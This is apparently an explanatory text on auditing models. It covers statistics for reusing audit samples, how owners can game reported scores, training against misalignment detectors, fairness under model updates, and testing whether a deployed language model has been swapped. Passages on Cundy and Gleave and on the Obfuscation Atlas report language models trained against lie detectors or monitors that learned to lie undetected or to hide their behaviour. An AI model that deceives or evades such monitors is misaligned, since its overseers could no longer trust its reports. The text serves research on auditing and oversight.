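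An auditor who sees only outputs cannot fully do the job of Angluin's teacher, so the usual substitute is to test each submission on a fresh random sample. Suppose the sample for the i-th submission is large enough that a model with violations on at least 1 in 1,000 inputs has at most a 0.05/2^i chance of passing. These probabilities add up to at most 5% however often the owner resubmits, and the auditor can safely reveal every counterexample because the next sample will be new. The first test takes 3,688 inputs, and each later test takes about 693 more than the one before.

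### Reusing one audit sample

An auditor may want to reuse a sample if fresh applicants are scarce. This is safe if the owner hears only "reject" and stops at the first approval. Only a rejection then leads to another submission, so the owner's list of successive submissions does not depend on the sample. (If the owner makes random choices, the same holds once those choices are fixed.) If each unacceptable predictor on a list of k passes with probability at most β, the probability that any of them passes is at most kβ. For 50 audits at β = 0.001, that bound is 0.05.

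For a violation rate of 1/1,000, β = 0.001 requires 6,905 clean checks, compared with 2,995 for a single audit at 5%. The auditor therefore needs only 2.3 times as many applicants for fifty attempts as for one. The same bound applies when an owner reruns a Seldonian algorithm after "no solution found" and reuses the safety test data.

An owner who continues after an approval, perhaps to get a more profitable version approved, can base each new submission on all the earlier verdicts. Over 50 audits, such an owner might submit any of up to 2^50 − 1 predictors, depending on the verdicts. Covering all of them takes 37,635 clean checks, still far fewer than the total needed to draw a fresh sample for each audit.

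Revealing counterexamples from the reused sample is much more dangerous. Suppose a predictor grants loans to all applicants without verified income, who make up one in 1,000 applicants. The sample of 6,905 contains about seven of them. If the auditor reveals one of them after each rejection, the owner can change the output for that applicant alone and resubmit. After about seven rejections, the predictor passes, although it still breaks rule P for nearly everyone the rule covers. An auditor who wants to explain a rejection should take the example from a separate sample.

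An owner can also use reported scores to learn about the sample. Suppose an owner with no idea who repays submits 501 random loan tables, and the auditor reports the accuracy of each on the same 1,000 past applicants. The owner reverses every table that scored below 50% and then submits the majority vote of all 501. After the reversals, each table is correct for only about 51.3% of the sample, but the vote is correct for about 71%. On new applicants, if D is uniform, the vote is correct only about half of the time. The bound kβ no longer applies, because the owner used scores from the sample to build the last submission.

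In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions called the Ladder. The auditor reports a new score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, say 5 percentage points, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the auditor repeats the old best score. Almost none of the 501 random tables would produce a new score, so the owner would learn very little from them.

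With a 5-point step, the reported score can rise at most 20 times, which limits how many different sequences of scores the owner can react to. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 17,900 applicants are then enough to keep the sample accuracy of all 501 submissions within 5 points of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Drawing a fresh sample for every submission would take nearly a million applicants.

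The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and others also proposed in 2015, requires the owner to have its own training data. The auditor compares a predictor's score on the training data with its score on the audit sample. If the two are close, the auditor reports the training score, which the owner could have computed without help. If they are far apart, the auditor reports the audit sample score with random noise added, and counts this answer toward a fixed limit. The auditor also adds noise to the threshold for "close".

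The noise limits how much any answer can depend on one applicant, which limits how closely the owner can fit a predictor to the sample. The sample size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of audits and roughly with the square root of the budget. Both remedies are for auditors who have to publish scores, since an auditor who only has to give the owner a verdict can keep the scores secret.

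### How likely an approved model is to be acceptable

As with a single audit, the share of approvals that are correct depends partly on how common acceptable models are among the candidates, so the bound kβ alone does not give that share.

Suppose half of 1,000 candidate models are acceptable, and the auditor approves 95% of the acceptable models and 10% of the rest. That is 475 acceptable models and 50 unacceptable ones, so 9.5% of the approved models are unacceptable. Now suppose owners train their models against the audit, and the share of unacceptable models that pass rises from 10% to 80%. The auditor then approves 400 unacceptable models along with the 475 acceptable ones, so 46% of the approved models are unacceptable. The audit hasn't changed, so an auditor who measured its error rates on models that weren't trained against it would still expect 9.5%.

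Resubmitting doesn't cause this problem if the owner discards each rejected model and draws another independently from the same source. The figure for the model that finally passes is still 9.5%. But if the owner resubmits the same unacceptable model, and each audit independently passes it with probability 10%, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An auditor should therefore keep a record of rejected models and be suspicious of near-copies.

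### Selecting with a detector or training against it

AI alignment researchers have argued about what a developer should do with an imperfect detector of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) supposes that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random until one passes ends up with an aligned model 50% of the time.

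If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects the figure to stay near 10%. In his example, every misaligned model that fails the detector has weights very similar to those of a misaligned model that passes, so training can produce a pass by changing the weights slightly. He compares the two strategies to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. This works on passers-by who had no warning, but fails if a poster has announced the sentence and a prize, because anyone can look up the translation.

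The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott admits that the 10% is a guess about how training would go. He also concedes that developers do not choose their next idea at random and can overfit to a validation test, though he considers this a much smaller problem in practice. Selection also works poorly when few of the candidate models are aligned. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

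*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, puts Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × Pr[pass | aligned] / Pr[pass | misaligned].

Training on the detector can raise the share of models that are aligned while making a pass weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose the share rises from 10% to 60%, but aligned models are now only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, instead of nine times. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 1.5 × 2 = 3, or 75%, compared with 50% under selection. With a small enough increase in the share, selection would do better. The reply's other main point is the cost of selection. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average, which a developer of very large models may not be able to afford.

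Both the reply and a comment on the original post object that training ideas do not succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, perhaps none of them work. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. If ten models have failed before it, the probability falls to 19%, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. An auditor therefore needs to know how many candidates the owner discarded before submitting one, including any that failed the owner's private tests.

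Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie. Simulated raters preferred the lie 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 5% of the time if the detector caught it. A model could therefore earn the highest reward by telling lies the detector would miss.

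The outcome depended on the training method. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best with a reward model trained on the raters' choices. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their answers. With a detector that caught 57%, one model lied 93% of the time, and almost all of its answers scored below the detection threshold. With a detector that caught 95%, a model lied 8% of the time. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, lied less than 25% of the time for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to the fact that GRPO lets the model try out answers and find which ones escape detection, much as the owner with 501 random tables used the scores.

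The result also depended on how strongly training penalized the model for departing from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying to nearly zero, but with a weak penalty the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. At the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same odd template, which happened to evade the detector.

The detector in this experiment always read the original model's activations, so the trained models could evade it only by changing the wording of their answers, not by changing their own activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises it, found both kinds of evasion in models trained on coding tasks, though strong penalties again produced honest models. Cundy and Gleave caution that more capable models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

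They recommend keeping some detectors out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a disagreement about how well this would work. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks a new probe will probably still work after developers train a model against one fixed probe. He is more worried about developers retraining the probe as the model trains. Bronson Schoen replies that the approach depends entirely on having a held-out detector that the training hasn't compromised, and he expects developers to go ahead without showing that they have one. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that training against one doesn't necessarily make the others fail.

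Experiments are needed to show how strongly the failures of different detectors are correlated. Researchers could train AuditBench's models against one auditing tool and measure how much worse the other tools become at finding the behaviour that remains. Until such results exist, an independent auditor has good reason to keep at least one test secret from the model's owner.

### Which updates preserve an approved property

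An approval applies to the function that the auditor examined, but lenders retrain their models as markets and applicants change. A manipulation-proof audit requires any new model to give the same answers to the auditor's queries, which may rule out useful updates as well as harmful ones. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the owner instead tell the auditor which class of models it may switch to, such as random forests in place of logistic regression. The auditor then looks for models in that class with the same gap in loan rates between two groups as the current model. The auditor does not need to know the current model's class.

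Weak auditing means finding one such model, and strong auditing means listing all of them. Ajarra and Basu call this list the prospect class, and allow the gaps to differ by up to ε. For a finite class F, they show that weak auditing needs on the order of

(18/ε²) · ln(8|F|/δ)

applicants. With 1,000 candidate models and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 86,000. For infinite classes, they replace the size of the class with a new measure, the SP dimension, which they say is never larger than the VC dimension.

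By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 9,223 women and 9,223 men is enough to estimate one model's gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating the gaps of the approved model and 1,000 candidate updates all to within 2 points, with the same overall confidence, takes 26,495 of each. If those estimates are all that accurate, any candidate whose observed gap is within 1 point of the approved model's observed gap has a true gap within 5 points of the approved model's true gap. The auditor can run the candidates without the owner's help, so most of this work requires no queries to the approved model.

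Two of Ajarra and Basu's claims go too far. Their definition of strong auditing requires the list to include every model whose gap differs by less than ε and exclude every model whose gap differs by more. No fixed sample size can ensure this for models very close to the boundary, even in a finite class, so an auditor has to accept either answer for those models. They also claim that even weak auditing is impossible for classes with infinite VC dimension. The class of all functions is a counterexample if income is continuous, because the auditor can start with a predictor that grants loans to every woman and to men above an income cut-off, then adjust the cut-off on a sample until the gap matches.

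In the experiments, the original model was a logistic regression and the updates were neural networks or random forests. According to the text, the error in the estimated gap stayed below 0.005, but the reported errors for 1,000 samples are 0.023 on the COMPAS data and 0.008 on student performance data.

Keeping the gap the same is also a weak condition. Ajarra and Basu measure the gap's absolute value, so a model that favours men by 5 points counts as equivalent to one that favours women by 5 points. An update could keep the gap but grant loans to entirely different people and start breaking rule P. The auditor has to check every approved property separately, which for a property such as rule P means a new audit.

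### Checking which model is running

The owner may also change the model without telling anyone. An auditor who kept a copy of the loan predictor can compare the copy's outputs with the live system's on a random sample of applicants. This comparison is harder for language models, because the same model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two distributions. The auditor gives the same prompts to a reference model and to the commercial service, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic is

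average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples.

The statistic has an expected value of zero if both samples come from the same distribution. The auditor can estimate how large a value chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two samples and recomputing the statistic.

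With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. The changes included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits. It usually detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text.

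Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published, for less than $1 per audit. All four services from Perplexity failed, as did three from Amazon, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies offer now.

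The test detects that a service has changed, but not whether it has become worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy. When a service is flagged, the auditor therefore has to check whether the new version still meets the criterion. An auditor who runs a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate should also expect three or four false alarms a year.

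A service that passes may still differ from the approved model. At this sample size, the test often missed even the changes made in the simulations. Like other tests of outputs, it can also miss a secret trigger, or a provider that recognises the test prompts and uses the approved model only for those. Zero-knowledge proofs could rule out a substitution for every answer they cover, but Gao and colleagues cite a case where one proof for a small image classifier took 41 minutes. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the auditor needs to collect the reference answers at the time of approval.
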